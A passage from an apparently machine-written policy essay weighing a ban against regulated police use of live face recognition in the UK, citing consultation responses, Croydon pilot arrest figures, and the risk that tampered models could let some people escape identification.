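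Supporters of a ban also doubt that safeguards work. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch warns Britain against copying the AI Act, whose protections it considers vague at best and easy to get round at worst. The exception to the Act's two-person rule gives this criticism some support. Liberty, another civil liberties group, prefers a model inspired by the Act, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses.

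The argument for regulated use is that face recognition helps police find people. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year, for offences that included rape. The pilot in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months from scans of almost half a million people, or roughly one arrest for every 2,800. The Home Office also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, but without a comparison with similar areas, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall. The arrests are better evidence, though police might have found some of those people anyway.

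Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends a layered law, with general rules and key safeguards in an Act and detailed requirements in secondary legislation that ministers can update more easily. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports police use of face recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent. A layered law would suit tampering because methods of altering and testing models change faster than Parliament can pass Acts.

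The risk of a hidden fault is a weaker argument for banning live identification than concerns about privacy and freedom of assembly, which would apply just as strongly to a perfect system. If the software misses one man, the police are no worse at finding him than they would be without it, unless they have cut back on other methods or treat the lack of a match as evidence. A ban on live identification would also leave passport gates and searches of recorded images exposed to the same faults.

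Tampering undermines the promise that regulated surveillance treats everybody alike, because a few well-connected people could escape it. A government that chooses regulation should therefore make individual retesting and independent access legal requirements, rather than leave each police force to negotiate them. Otherwise, a regulator could confirm that a force had followed every procedure and still not know whom its system was unable to recognise.
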